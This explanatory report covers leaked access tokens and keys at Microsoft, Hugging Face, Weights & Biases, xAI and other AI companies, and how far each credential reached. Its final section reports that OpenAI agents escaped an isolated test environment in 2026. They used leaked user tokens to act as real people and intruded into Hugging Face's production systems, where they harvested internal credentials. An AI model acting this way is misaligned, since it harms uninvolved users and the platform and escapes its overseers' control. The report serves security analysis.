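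| User delegation SAS | Temporary key issued to an Entra identity | Seven days | Token and logs identify the creator | Revoke the temporary key or change the creator's roles |

User delegation SAS was already available in a limited form when Microsoft's researchers published their link. Microsoft announced a preview on September 16, 2019, ten months before the token first appeared in the repository, but *Announcing user delegation SAS tokens preview for Azure Storage Blobs* offered it only "for non-production use", which was a reason not to rely on it for a public release.

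The seven-day limit was a bigger obstacle for a permanent download link. A read-only service SAS for the models' container, linked to a stored access policy, would have suited this purpose better. Azure had offered that option since at least 2012.

### Amazon's and Google's signed links

Amazon's storage service, S3, has a similar feature called a presigned URL. A link created in Amazon's web console lasts at most 12 hours, and one created with code or a command lasts at most seven days, according to AWS's *Download and upload objects with presigned URLs*. Either link stops working earlier if someone revokes, deletes or deactivates the credential that signed it.

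An AWS presigned URL includes the ID of the signer's access key, as an example in AWS's *Authenticating Requests* shows. Amazon checks the signer's permissions when the request arrives, and AWS's *Overview of presigned URLs* explains that it refuses the request if the signer no longer has permission for it. The signature covers the details of one request, so changing the file name invalidates the link. Someone who found a presigned URL for an image model could not have edited it to download a backup from the same store.

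Google Cloud's current signed URLs also last at most seven days. The signer is usually a service account, an identity used by software, and the URL stops working if that account loses permission to access the file.

These rules closely resemble those for a user delegation SAS. But with an account SAS, an employee's links keep working after she leaves, because they are signed with the storage account's key.

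Because Amazon's presigned URLs last at most seven days, a team that wants permanent public downloads would normally make the files public in the storage settings, which administrators can see and audit. On Azure, the team can get the same result with a long-lived SAS that no administrator can see.

### The PC Manager downloads

A token that allows writing is unsafe even if it has a shorter lifetime and a narrower scope. In 2023, Trend Micro found two tokens in the download links for PC Manager, Microsoft's maintenance utility for Windows, and reported them to Microsoft as ZDI-23-1527 and ZDI-23-1528. Each was a service SAS for one container, had no stored access policy, and was due to expire within months. But both allowed anyone to read, write, delete and list files.

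The first token was in a public file for WinGet, a program that installs Windows software from the command line. WinGet reads the installer's address from this file, downloads the installer and runs it. The storage container the token opened held 384 gigabytes, probably including many releases of PC Manager. The earliest such token Trend Micro found in the WinGet files dated from November 4, 2022, so an intruder could have replaced installers for about ten months.

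WinGet guards against such a replacement by comparing the download with a SHA-256 hash of the installer, which is stored in the same public file. An intruder with the SAS could change the installer but not the hash, which was on GitHub, so WinGet would have warned the user about the mismatch. Trend Micro pointed out that some users might have continued anyway, since the file came from Microsoft.

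The download button on PC Manager's official website led to the second token. The button opened a Microsoft short link, which redirected the browser to a different storage account with a container of about 127 gigabytes. Trend Micro considered this route more dangerous. The browser would not have compared the download with a published hash, and some versions of PC Manager updated themselves automatically, so a malicious file might have reached existing users as well.

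Software companies sign their installers with a private key so that Windows can identify the publisher. Trend Micro found no signing certificates in the storage account, so a replacement installer would have lacked Microsoft's signature, which would have made an attack through the website harder. An intruder could have tried to get around this with a stolen certificate from another company or a compressed folder of scripts. Trend Micro did not test an attack on users and did not report finding any altered installers.

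The installer in the WinGet link had September 18, 2023 in its file name, and the token was due to expire exactly 180 days later, on March 16, 2024. Microsoft's release process probably created a new 180-day token with the same excessive permissions for each version, which may explain how the mistake lasted so long. If so, the short lifetimes did little to limit the exposure, because each release published another token with write access.

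The WinGet link was also harder to recognize than the one in the AI repository. Its address used a PC Manager web domain with no sign of Azure, and Trend Micro learned the storage account's name from an error message. Trend Micro therefore recommends that scanners look for the fields of a service SAS, whatever the domain.

Microsoft first replaced the excessive permissions with read-only ones. It later pointed the links to its app store and removed the tokens from the WinGet files. But publishing a new link does not disable the old token, and copies of the old tokens remained in the public history on GitHub. To disable them, Microsoft would also have had to replace the account keys, and Trend Micro does not mention whether Microsoft did. If it did not, anyone who had saved the old links could have continued to overwrite files in those containers until March 2024.

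## Hugging Face tokens found in public code, 2023

Eleven weeks after Microsoft disclosed its storage leak, the AI security startup Lasso announced that it had found 1,681 working Hugging Face tokens in public code. These tokens lack the worst defect of an account SAS, because Hugging Face knows which user each one belongs to and can disable it without affecting the others. But the usual kind of token gave access to everything its owner could open, even if the script containing it needed much less.

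### User tokens and organizations

A Hugging Face user creates a token on the site's settings page and gives it to a program that needs to download or upload files. The token is "hf_" followed by a string of characters. The string does not contain the token's owner or permissions, which Hugging Face keeps in its own records.

Hugging Face calls its two older token types, read and write, classic tokens. A read token gives access to every repository its owner can read, including private ones. A write token can also change every repository its owner can change. Hugging Face's *User access tokens* explains that this includes the repositories of any organization the owner belongs to.

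An organization is a shared account for a company, laboratory or project, and each member has a role in it, such as read, write or admin. A member can use a token for an action only if both the token's type and the member's role permit it. A write token cannot change an organization's models if its owner has only a read role, and neither can an administrator's read token.

Suppose a student creates a write token to upload her first model and leaves it in a public script. Two years later, an AI company hires her and adds her to its organization with a write role. Anyone who finds the token in the old script can now change the company's models, although neither she nor the company has changed the token. If she leaves and the company removes her from the organization, the token loses that access but can still be used to read her private files.

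An account SAS can also end up giving access to more than its creator expected, but only within one storage account, whereas a classic Hugging Face token can give access to the files of several employers at once. However, the token's owner can delete it from the settings page at any time. Hugging Face recommends creating a separate token for each program, so that deleting one does not interrupt the others.

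### Lasso's search

In November 2023, researchers at Lasso used the search functions of GitHub and Hugging Face to look for strings in the format of a Hugging Face token, and found ways around each site's limit on displayed results. Lanyado (2023) described the study in *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*.

Lasso then sent each string to Hugging Face's identity endpoint, an address that programs use to check which account they are logged in to. If the token worked, the endpoint returned the owner's username and email address, the token's permissions, and the owner's organizations and rights in each. Lasso used the replies to list the models and datasets each owner could access and to email the owners a warning.

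The identity check makes Lasso's count more reliable than Wiz's list of credentials in the Microsoft backups, because Wiz did not report testing any of those credentials. The check would have been just as useful to a thief. A Hugging Face token looks like a random string, but a single request reveals its owner's name and which companies' files it opens. An SAS link shows its permissions, but someone who finds one has to explore the storage account to learn whose files it holds.

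| Lasso's figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 1,681 | Tokens that worked when Lasso tested them, from GitHub and Hugging Face together |
| 723 | Organizations whose accounts the tokens gave access to |
| 655 | Tokens with write permission, or 39% of the total |
| 77 | Tokens with write access to an organization, or just under 5% of the total |
| 14 | Datasets that the tokens could alter, with tens or hundreds of thousands of downloads a month |
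| Over 10,000 | Private models within reach |
| Over 2,500 | Datasets associated with those models |

Journalists read two of these figures differently. Lanyado wrote that 655 users' tokens had write permission, "77 of them to various organizations". The table treats both numbers as counts of tokens, which is the plain reading of that sentence. TechTarget's *Exposed Hugging Face API tokens jeopardized GenAI models* instead attributes the 655 tokens to organizations. The Register, as quoted in Slashdot's *Exposed Hugging Face API Tokens Offered Full Access To Meta's Llama 2*, gives 77 as the number of organizations exposed to changes and describes the 655 as the vast majority of cases, although they were a minority of the 1,681 tokens.

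On the plain reading, most of the write tokens could change only their owners' personal repositories, and access to most of the 723 organizations was probably read-only. Lasso did not publish how many organizations' files an intruder could have altered. The number could be higher than 77, since one person's token may cover several organizations, or lower, if several of the tokens belonged to people in the same organization.

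Lanyado wrote that the researchers were able to "steal" over ten thousand private models. The quotation marks are in the original, which suggests that the researchers listed the models but did not copy them all. The average was about six models per token, but the distribution was probably very uneven, since a single token leaked in 2025 gave access to about 1,000 private models. Lasso did not sort the models, so some may have been unreleased commercial products and others a student's failed experiments.

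### Write access to Llama, Pythia and Bloom

Lanyado reported full read and write access to three organizations whose language models had millions of downloads: Meta's meta-llama, which publishes Llama 2; EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that publishes Pythia; and BigScience Workshop, the research collaboration that made Bloom. To demonstrate the access, the researchers created a model repository named "test" in Meta's organization.

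Creating an empty repository does not prove that a token can replace an existing model such as Llama 2, because Hugging Face has a contributor role that lets users create repositories in an organization but change only the ones they created. Lasso's claim of full access is still probably right, because it had seen the token owner's rights in the identity endpoint's reply. Testing the claim on a real model would have put that model's users at risk.

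An intruder could have hidden code in a model file, as Wiz warned about Microsoft's checkpoints, or added misleading examples to one of the 14 datasets. Such a change would have been easier to notice than one in Microsoft's storage account, because Hugging Face repositories have a public history of changes. It would have appeared there under the token owner's name, unless the intruder also erased the history. But few people read the history before downloading a model, and Hugging Face's software fetches the newest version unless the user asks for an older one.

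Lanyado wrote in the headline that the exposed tokens had left "millions" of Llama, Bloom and Pythia users vulnerable. The article gives only the number of downloads, which is likely much higher than the number of users because an automated system may download the same model many times. Lasso did not report finding any altered models or datasets.

### Retired tokens that still worked

Lasso also searched for organization tokens, an older type that belonged to an organization rather than to a member. Hugging Face had announced it was retiring them, and its Python library blocked logins with them. The researchers edited their copy of the library to skip this check. The tokens still didn't give them write access, but they did give read access, which the researchers used to download a private model belonging to Microsoft.

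The library's check ran on the user's computer, where the user could change it. To retire a type of token, a service has to reject it on its own servers, which Hugging Face was apparently already doing for write requests.

Hugging Face may have deliberately left read access on for its deprecated organization tokens. In the company forum thread *Organization API token deprecation*, a customer, frisokingma, asked how to manage a program's token if the employee who created it leaves, now that organization tokens were being retired. A staff member replied that Hugging Face would remove support for organization tokens completely only after it had released tokens with a narrower scope. Retiring tokens slowly keeps customers' programs running, but it also keeps leaked tokens working, including ones the organization may think no longer work. Hugging Face ended the read access after Lasso reported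 it.

### What the study leaves open

Lasso did not report whether anyone else had used the tokens or how long they had been public. The code's change history would have shown when each owner added a token, as it did for Microsoft's link, but Lasso did not publish those dates. Hugging Face was in a better position than Microsoft to look for misuse, because each token belonged to one user and the company may have had records of the requests made with it. In its statement to TechTarget, Hugging Face did not mention looking for misuse.

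The true number of exposed tokens was probably higher. GitHub's code search covers only the current version of a repository's main branch, so it misses tokens that remain only in the history. Lasso also did not report how many tokens were in use or how many people had created them, so its count shows that the mistake was common among people who publish AI code, but not what share of Hugging Face's users had made it.

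### The response in 2023

Lasso wrote to every user and organization it had identified. According to Lanyado, many of them, including Meta, Google, Microsoft and the software company VMware, revoked their tokens and removed them from the code on the same day. Revoking a token took a few clicks and, unlike revoking an account SAS, affected only the programs that used that token.

Hugging Face told TechTarget that it had invalidated all the tokens Lasso detected. It said the tokens had leaked because users posted them on Hugging Face, GitHub and other sites, and advised people not to publish tokens on any site that hosts code. It said it was working with GitHub to stop valid tokens from appearing in public repositories, and that it would let companies set narrower permissions.

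Lanyado partly blamed the hosting platforms, which in Lasso's view took no active steps to protect users whose tokens had leaked. The article recommended that Hugging Face continually scan for its own tokens and revoke them or notify their owners. GitHub already revoked its own tokens when they appeared in public repositories.

The criticism is fair, even though the users published the tokens themselves. Some of the tokens were in code on Hugging Face's own site, and the company could recognize and disable them more easily than anyone else. Lasso has an interest in the argument because it sells security products for AI systems, but Hugging Face could scan for tokens without buying anything from Lasso.

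### The Spaces incident, May 2024

Developers using Spaces, Hugging Face's service for hosting AI applications, can store tokens and passwords as "secrets" instead of writing them into the code. The application can read these secrets while it runs, but they are not public.

On May 31, 2024, Hugging Face announced that it had detected unauthorized access to its Spaces platform earlier that week and suspected that the intruder had reached some of the stored secrets (*Space secrets leak disclosure*, 2024). It did not explain how the intruder got in, and TechTarget reported that the number of affected users was unclear.

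Hugging Face revoked a number of its tokens that were among the secrets and emailed the tokens' owners. It also advised users to replace any key or token. Applications in Spaces often use other companies' services, and Hugging Face could not revoke keys issued by companies such as OpenAI or Amazon. The company hired outside forensic specialists and reported the incident to law enforcement and data protection authorities.

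The developers had stored their tokens where Hugging Face told them to, and the platform's own security failed. Searching public code would not have helped, because these tokens, unlike the ones Lasso found, were never in it. The possible damage from each stolen token depended on what it allowed and how soon somebody revoked it.

Several of the changes Hugging Face announced addressed those two factors. It removed organization tokens entirely, which it said would make access easier to trace. This came nearly six months after Lasso had used one to download Microsoft's model. Hugging Face also improved its detection of leaked tokens so it could invalidate more of them itself, and began using a key management service, a system that guards encryption keys, for the secrets in Spaces.

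Hugging Face had also made fine-grained tokens the default. The user who creates one chooses which repositories or organizations it covers and what it can do there, so a program that downloads one private model can have a token for that model alone. The company planned to retire classic tokens "in the near future", once fine-grained tokens could do everything classic ones could.

### Classic tokens in 2026

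Hugging Face has not yet retired classic tokens. It still lists read and write tokens alongside fine-grained ones in its current documentation, but recommends only the fine-grained type for programs in regular use. In another move toward fine-grained tokens, version 1.0 of its Python library dropped an old check for write permission because, the company explained, the check no longer made sense with them.

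A fine-grained token can still grant broad access. In July 2026, Hugging Face's *Fine-Grained Token Presets* (2026) introduced ready-made sets of permissions, including Read-Only, Write and Full Access. With the presets, users don't have to work through a long list of permissions, and a guide can link directly to a suitable preset. But a user in a hurry can choose Full Access just as easily, and attach an organization to the token with one more click.

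The documentation describes no expiry date for ordinary user tokens, whether classic or fine-grained, and no way for an administrator to set a maximum lifetime. A token may therefore work for years if nobody revokes it.

Automated publishing is the main exception. Since June 2026, programs running on GitHub or a similar service have been able to upload to Hugging Face without a long-lived token stored in their code or settings, according to Hugging Face's *Changelog*. At the start of each run, the service issues the program a signed statement of its identity. Hugging Face checks the statement and gives the program a short-lived token, which can be limited to one repository. The method does not cover scripts that researchers run on their own laptops.

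### Administrator controls

Organizations that pay for a Team or Enterprise plan can restrict their members' tokens. Hugging Face's *Tokens Management* describes a page where administrators can see which tokens have access to the organization and look for any that are too broad, unused or very old. They can also choose one of three token policies.

| Policy | Classic tokens | Fine-grained tokens |
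|---|---|---|
| Allow user tokens (the default) | Accepted | Accepted |
| Fine-grained tokens only | Rejected | Accepted |
| Administrator approval | Rejected | Accepted once an administrator approves them |

If the student's new employer had rejected classic tokens, her forgotten token could not have opened the company's private models, even if nobody there knew it existed. The approval policy adds a check on what each fine-grained token can do. But Hugging Face automatically approves administrators' tokens, so the members with the most power can create a broad token without anyone else reviewing it.

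On the Enterprise plan, an administrator can also revoke a member's token under any policy. The token then permanently stops working for that organization but still works for the owner's other files. This protects the company's models without cutting the employee off from personal projects, but a thief who has the token can still use it to reach those other files.

Organizations without a paid plan have none of these controls, so they depend on each member to choose a token with narrow permissions and keep it private. These organizations can include volunteer research groups, whose models can be as widely used as a company's.

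Enterprise customers also have a new answer to frisokingma's question about employees who leave. In June 2026, Hugging Face introduced service accounts, which belong to the organization and are meant for automated programs. They serve much the same purpose as the organization tokens that the company removed in 2024, but use only fine-grained tokens, which administrators can replace or revoke one at a time.

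### Revocation by strangers

Anyone who finds a leaked Hugging Face token can now disable it by sending it to a public address, without logging in. Hugging Face then invalidates the token everywhere at once and emails its owner. One request can include several tokens, so a team that repeated Lasso's search today could disable the tokens it found without waiting for hundreds of owners to respond.

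Hugging Face gives the same reply whether or not the token exists, so a thief can't use this address to find out which strings are real. This precaution achieves little because the identity endpoint shows whether a token is real and also returns the owner's name.

A stranger can also break a company's running programs this way, but only if they already have the token, and with a write token they could do much worse. A sudden failure and an email from Hugging Face are better for the owner than a working token in public code.

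### Leaks since the reforms

People still publish tokens. GitGuardian, which sells secret scanning, reports 114 Hugging Face tokens per million commits (saved sets of changes to code) in *Hugging Face user access token*. The figure does not show how many of the tokens still worked.

The academic study *Your Space is My Zone* (2026) searched AI applications on Hugging Face and two similar sites, ModelScope and Replicate, for tokens of all kinds. It found 3,418 different tokens in 4,846 applications, including keys for OpenAI, GitHub and the messaging service Telegram. The total therefore cannot be compared with Lasso's count, which covers only Hugging Face tokens.

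Most of the tokens were in source code. The code of 3,209 Hugging Face applications contained 2,934 of them. Hugging Face scans for tokens with a program called TruffleHog, which evidently missed many of these. The study's figures imply that it covered about 939,000 applications, so about one in 290 had a token in its code. Far more applications, 132,853, used Hugging Face's secrets feature.

Secrets that a developer keeps out of the code can still leak through a second token. The researchers found 1,807 public applications with Dev Mode on, a setting that lets a developer edit an application while it runs. In 15 of them, the logs exposed a token that gave access to the editing panel. An attacker with that token could have taken the application's models and secrets.

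## Experiment-tracker keys and other leaks at AI companies, 2025

Wiz's November 2025 *Exposure Report* describes a leading AI company that leaked a Hugging Face token for about 1,000 private models, along with several keys for the experiment tracker Weights & Biases. The keys exposed training data for many private models.

### What an experiment tracker stores

A researcher may train a model hundreds of times with small changes and later need to know which settings gave which result. If she adds a few lines to her training script, software from the company Weights & Biases sends a record of each run to a server, where her colleagues can compare the runs in charts.

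Besides scores, the record can include the run's settings, everything the program printed to the screen, measurements of the graphics chips, sample images and the code itself, according to the release notes for the Weights & Biases Python software. If the researcher's code differs from the version in her team's shared repository, the software can save the difference too. The tracker may therefore hold code that she never uploaded to GitHub, and if her script printed a password, the log will contain it.

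Larger files go into artifacts, versioned collections of files such as datasets or checkpoints. An artifact can also refer to files in the team's own cloud storage. Someone who opens such an artifact normally learns the files' address but still needs permission from the storage service to download them.

That separation is getting weaker in Weave, a Weights & Biases product that records what AI applications do. Since August 2026, Weave has converted references to files in a customer's own storage into short-lived signed links so that images and audio appear on the page, according to Weights & Biases' *Supported W&B Server releases*. A stolen key for a Weave project might now be enough to fetch those files.

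### What a key gives access to

Programs log in to Weights & Biases with an API key, which is a bearer token. Weights & Biases' *Manage API keys* lists three types of key.

| Key | Owner | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A user | Every organization the user belongs to |
| Team service account | An account for automated programs | One team |
| Organization service account | An account for automated programs | All teams in the organization |

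The Weights & Biases documentation describes no read-only key. The company says a service account can read and write in every project it covers, except restricted projects, where a project administrator has to add it first. A script that only downloads a dataset therefore runs with a key that can also upload one.

An intruder could use such a key to add a new version of a dataset or model. The tracker keeps earlier versions, so the upload would not destroy the original, whereas overwriting a file in Microsoft's exposed storage account could have. But a script set to load the newest version would load the intruder's. Teams can also set up automations that start when someone attaches a particular label to a version, and an intruder might be able to trigger one. Wiz did not report any such tampering.

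Personal keys have the same weakness as classic Hugging Face tokens. If a researcher works for a company and also advises a university lab, a key she leaves in the lab's public code may give access to the company's projects. Enterprise customers of the shared cloud service can prevent this by accepting only keys that belong to their organization. An administrator has to set this restriction through the API because the web application has no setting for it.

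The documentation mentions no expiry date for any type of key, and an exposed key stays valid until somebody deletes it. Deletion takes effect immediately, but it stops every training job that uses the key. To avoid this, a team has to create a second key, update its scripts and then delete the first. If a key has been exposed, Weights & Biases advises customers to delete it before updating their scripts.

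An administrator can see who owns each key in the organization and when it was last used. This may show that a forgotten key is still in use, but not whether the owner or a thief is using it. Weights & Biases added key information to the audit logs for customers with dedicated or self-managed servers in June 2026. In August it let administrators edit or delete any key in the organization, which helps when the employee who leaked a key has left or does not reply.

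Large customers can also run some automated jobs without API keys. The job instead presents a signed statement from the company's own identity system, much as automated programs can now do on Hugging Face. A service account that uses this method can't own API keys, so its scripts contain no key to leak.

### Why scanners missed the keys

Hugging Face tokens begin with "hf_", which makes them easy to find in code. Older Weights & Biases keys had no prefix, according to GitGuardian's *Weights & Biases API Key*, and Weights & Biases says they are 40 characters long. Git's IDs for saved changes are commonly the same length, so a scanner that flagged every 40-character string would raise a huge number of false alarms. Scanners therefore need other clues, such as the name of the service nearby.

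The main scanners were late to detect the key. GitGuardian introduced a detector in July 2025, according to its *Detection Engine Updates Version 2.144* (2025). GitHub followed within about two months, but its *Secret Protection expands default pattern support* (2025) shows that it did not yet block uploads containing the key. GitHub began blocking them by default in March 2026, according to its *Secret scanning pattern updates* (2026).

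Earlier in 2025, Wiz spent a month searching thousands of public repositories for working credentials. Wiz's *Leaking Secrets in the Age of AI* lists Weights & Biases keys among the most common AI credentials that at least one popular scanner missed. These keys were the most common working secret in both shell scripts and YAML configuration files, which people use to launch training jobs.

They were also the third most frequent in notebooks, the file type with the most leaks. A notebook stores code together with its output. A developer can follow the usual advice and load a key from outside the code, but then print the settings to check that everything loaded. The notebook saves the printed key, and anyone who opens the published file can read it.

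Weights & Biases now issues keys of about 86 characters, which its Python library has accepted since October 28, 2025. The new keys are probably easier to recognize. According to *Supported secret scanning patterns*, GitHub blocks only recent token formats that it can identify with confidence, because older ones cause more false alarms.

However, creating a new key doesn't cancel an old one. A 40-character key that a student published in 2022 still works unless somebody has deleted it, and GitHub may not stop someone else from publishing another.

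GitGuardian reports 13.5 Weights & Biases keys per million commits, compared with 114 Hugging Face tokens. Hugging Face probably has more users, but the difference may also reflect how hard older Weights & Biases keys are to spot. GitGuardian does not classify its Weights & Biases detector as high-recall, so it may miss many real keys.

GitGuardian or a thief can use a single request to find out what a Weights & Biases key gives access to. But GitGuardian cannot revoke the key. Unlike the finder of a Hugging Face token, anyone who finds a Weights & Biases key has to persuade someone else to act.

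### The Forbes AI 50 study

Wiz's November study covered the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private AI companies that includes Anthropic, the workplace-search company Glean and the data-center company Crusoe. It did not cover large public companies such as Google, Meta and Microsoft. Of the companies whose leaks it found, Wiz named only ElevenLabs and LangChain.

A conventional scan covers a company's official GitHub account. Wiz assumed that GitHub and other security vendors had already run such scans, so it extended its search to places they often skip.

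| Place | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Commit history | Earlier versions of files, including lines that someone has since deleted |
| Forks and deleted forks | Copies of a repository under other accounts; GitHub can keep a deleted copy's changes available through related repositories |
| Workflow logs | Text that automated tests and builds print as they run |
| Gists | Short files that people share outside a repository |

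Wiz also searched the personal accounts of people connected to each company. It started with the employees on the company's public member list, then looked for others among the company's followers, its code contributors, and accounts with the company's name in their profile. It found more candidates through matching accounts on Hugging Face and npm, a site for JavaScript packages. Wiz confirmed who belonged to the company with manual and automated checks, but did not say how often these were wrong.

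In its earlier search, 56% of the secrets that could affect a company were in employees' own repositories, which suggested that personal accounts were worth searching.

Of the AI 50 companies on GitHub, 65% had at least one verified leak. Verification matters because public code contains many expired keys and made-up examples that look real.

### What the 65% covers

Wiz's report opens by giving the share of companies leaking secrets on GitHub as 65% of 50, which can't be exact because that would be 32.5 companies. Wiz later says it excluded "the few" companies without a GitHub presence, but not how many. If it excluded between one and seven, the only counts that round to 65% are 28, 30, 31 and 32 companies, or 56% to 64% of the full list. SecurityWeek reported the exclusion correctly, but SecureWorld's *Two-Thirds of Leading AI Companies Leaking Secrets on GitHub, Report Finds* (2025) applied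 the percentage to the full list.

The count also gives a company that exposed its unreleased models the same weight as one whose employee published a key for a minor outside service. According to SecurityWeek, the leaks included credentials for Hugging Face and Weights & Biases, as well as for Flickr, a photo-sharing site, and Infura, which connects programs to blockchains. Wiz wrote that some of the leaks could have exposed private models or training data, but did not say how many.

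Wiz added that the companies with leaks were worth more than $400 billion in total, but that figure has no clear relation to the damage the leaked keys could have done.

Wiz found no leak at one AI company with 60 public repositories and 28 members in its GitHub organization, but found that another had leaked a secret despite having no public repositories and only 14 members. These results don't support the researchers' initial hypothesis that any AI company with a big enough presence on GitHub "DEFINITELY" had exposed secrets.

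The second company's secret was probably in an employee's account, since it must have been outside the company's own public repositories. A scanner that checked only those repositories would have missed it. Wiz thought the company with 60 repositories probably managed its secrets well, which is plausible, but Wiz offered no evidence of this. The company may have been lucky, or Wiz may have missed something.

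### The limits of vendor scans

Wiz sells a secret scanner. In its earlier study, it listed the AI keys that rival tools missed and said its own product detected most of them. Its first recommendation in November was that companies start scanning their public code immediately. Lasso and GitGuardian have similar commercial interests.

The vendors' commercial interest is little reason to doubt that the leaks were real, since a vendor can test whether a credential works. It is more likely to affect what vendors count and how they present it. The percentage of companies with any leak makes a stronger headline, but it would be more useful to know how many companies had models that a stranger could have downloaded.

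Vendors also rarely publish enough for others to repeat the work. In the earlier study, Wiz found secrets at around 20% of the organizations it checked, but it did not fully explain how it chose them and said the study was not systematic. That figure is not comparable with the later 65% for AI startups, because Wiz searched more places the second time and chose the companies differently. The earlier report's summary also says that four of the five most common secrets were related to AI, while its main text says three.

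Some of the secrecy is reasonable. If Wiz had named companies that had not yet replaced their keys, thieves would have known where to look. Researchers also have good reason to stop once they have confirmed what a key opens, because downloading a company's models would add to the harm. As a result, these studies can show that an exposed key gave access, but usually not whether anyone else used it.

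A scan can also miss leaks, because it finds only credentials in formats the scanner recognizes, and Wiz scanned only public material on GitHub. The share of these companies that had exposed a working credential of any kind is therefore probably higher than 65%, though probably less than 65% had exposed models or training data.

### The company with 1,000 private models

Wiz did not have permission to name the company whose Hugging Face token leaked, so it had evidently reached someone there. The token was in a deleted fork, where Lasso's 2023 search would have missed it.

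The Weights & Biases keys belonged to several employees. Wiz wrote that they "leaked the training data for many private models". This could mean the datasets the models learned from, which teams can store as artifacts, or the records of training runs, which are what a tracker mainly holds. Datasets might contain personal or licensed material, and a competitor could learn from the records which methods had worked. Whichever Wiz meant, the keys probably gave access to run records if the employees used the tracker in the ordinary way.

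Wiz did not say whether these were the same models that the Hugging Face token gave access to. If they were, a thief could have taken both the models and information about how to make better ones. The report also leaves out how long the credentials were public, whether they allowed changes, and whether anyone else had used them.

LangChain, which makes software for building applications on language models, leaked several keys for LangSmith, its service for monitoring such applications. Some of the keys covered the whole organization and let the holder manage it and list its members. That list would help an attacker choose whom to target next.

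### Warnings that went unanswered

LangChain and ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, fixed their leaks promptly. But almost half of Wiz's warnings did not reach the company or received no reply. Many companies had no official channel for such reports. Earlier in 2025, Wiz had also contacted founders and employees of small startups by email or social media, and most did not answer.

Lasso got a better response in 2023, but several of the companies that acted quickly had large security teams. A startup may have nobody assigned to read reports of leaked keys, and a researcher who cannot revoke the key can only keep contacting the company.

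### The xAI key

A member of the technical staff at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, left a key in a public GitHub repository. GitGuardian's system detected it and alerted the employee on March 2, 2025. On April 30, 59 days later, GitGuardian found that the key still worked and wrote to xAI's security team. KrebsOnSecurity (2025), the news site of the journalist Brian Krebs, reported the case the next day.

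The team told GitGuardian to submit the report through xAI's bug bounty program. A few hours later, the repository disappeared from GitHub. That did not disable the key, and KrebsOnSecurity did not report when xAI revoked it, so the 59 days are a minimum.

GitGuardian found that the key gave access to at least 60 private or specially adapted language models. They included an unreleased version of xAI's chatbot Grok and models named tweet-rejector and grok-spacex-2024-11-04. GitGuardian's Eric Fourrier said xAI seemed to have trained some of the models further on data from SpaceX and Tesla, two of Musk's other companies.

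The key let its holder send questions to the models and read the answers. KrebsOnSecurity did not report that the key also let users download the weights, as the Hugging Face token in Wiz's study may have done. Philippe Caturegli of the security consultancy Seralys, who first publicized the leak, thought a patient user might still have extracted confidential details from a model trained on internal documents, but he saw no sign that the key exposed user data or government records. GitGuardian's marketing chief suggested that an attacker could alter a model or plant code in xAI's software, but nothing in KrebsOnSecurity's article shows that the key permitted either.

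In July 2025, KrebsOnSecurity reported that Marko Elez, an employee of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, had accidentally published another xAI key over a weekend. The key gave access to more than four dozen models. A search limited to xAI's own repositories and staff might have missed it.

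## AI agents that used exposed tokens, 2026

None of the companies that found the leaked links and keys described so far reported that a stranger had exploited one. In 2026, AI agents being trained and tested at OpenAI found Hugging Face tokens that users had left in public and used them, at first to look for a missing file and later in an intrusion into Hugging Face's own systems.

The intrusion took place in July 2026, after OpenAI models escaped the isolated environment where the company was testing them. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. It has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions and went looking for them there.

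| Date in 2026 | Exposed credentials | What agents did with them |
|---|---|---|
| May 13 | One Hugging Face user token | Looked for a missing file |
| May 26 | Six Hugging Face user tokens | Created a repository and hosted a small web application |
| July 9 | A credential for an account at another service | Uploaded and stored files |
| July 10 | 14 Hugging Face user tokens with write access | Checked them and passed them to other agents; the intrusion began the next day |

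### The tokens used in May

On May 13, an agent in a training run with web access needed a protein database file that it could not open. It searched public sites for the file, then reasoned that the exercise might have come from Hugging Face and searched there using a user token that was already public. OpenAI does not say where the agent found the token or whether the token gave access to anything private.

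On May 26, the agents found six public tokens and used them to make changes on Hugging Face. At 20:04 UTC, an agent saved a file to a repository associated with a user. The first request to create a repository came eleven minutes later and used the same token. This order suggests that the file went into an existing repository, although OpenAI does not say whose it was or whether the owner noticed. By 21:08, agents had put small web applications on Hugging Face's Spaces service through two accounts.

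The agents also requested access to two gated benchmark datasets, whose owners require users to apply. They probably used a leaked token, in which case each request carried the name of a real user who knew nothing about it. OpenAI does not report whether either request succeeded.

The public learned more about these events in September. According to CNA's *Exclusive-OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters story, researchers who reviewed the activity said that the agents had hijacked user accounts and probed the site for vulnerabilities as early as May. Cross (2026) reports in *AI Agents Infiltrated Hugging Face Months Before Hack* that the researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller identified the activity and that two accounts were compromised. These may be the two accounts that OpenAI's record mentions for May 26. "Hijacked" may overstate what happened, since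 a token lets its holder act as the user but does not lock the user out.

Cross writes that OpenAI had acknowledged only one specific action from this period, using a credential to look for a biology file. OpenAI's technical report also describes the six tokens. But an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company privately notified Hugging Face after reviewing Wiedermann-Moeller's findings, which suggests that Hugging Face had not known the full extent of the activity.

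OpenAI has no evidence that the May 26 activity, which took place in an unrelated research workload, was connected to the July intrusion. Outside checks on this are limited. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, independently reviewed the incident but focused on July 7 to 13 and did not cover the earlier training incidents.

### The 14 tokens and Hugging Face's production systems

On the morning of July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user tokens in a single public dataset. It confirmed that their accounts had write access, and it made the tokens available to other agents.

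The dataset was on Hugging Face, which Lasso had urged in 2023 to scan continually for its own tokens. These 14 still worked when the agent found them. OpenAI does not describe the dataset. Many datasets consist of code or text copied from elsewhere. If this one did, the tokens' owners may never have known that it existed, and deleting a token from the original file would not have removed it from the dataset.

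Write access let the agents upload datasets to Hugging Face, whose production systems, the computers that run the live service, process them automatically. Flaws in the processing software then gave the agents access to parts of those systems. The tokens alone did not give this access, because they belonged to ordinary users, who cannot log in to the production computers. An agent uploaded the first malicious dataset about 19 hours after the discovery of the 14 tokens.

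From there, the agents ran commands on 41 production workers, the programs that process datasets. They gained full control of at least one production machine, read limited internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud storage, internal network and staff messaging, along with dozens of keys for other companies' services. These credentials and keys were unpublished secrets from inside Hugging Face's systems, and they account for much more of the damage than the 14 user tokens.

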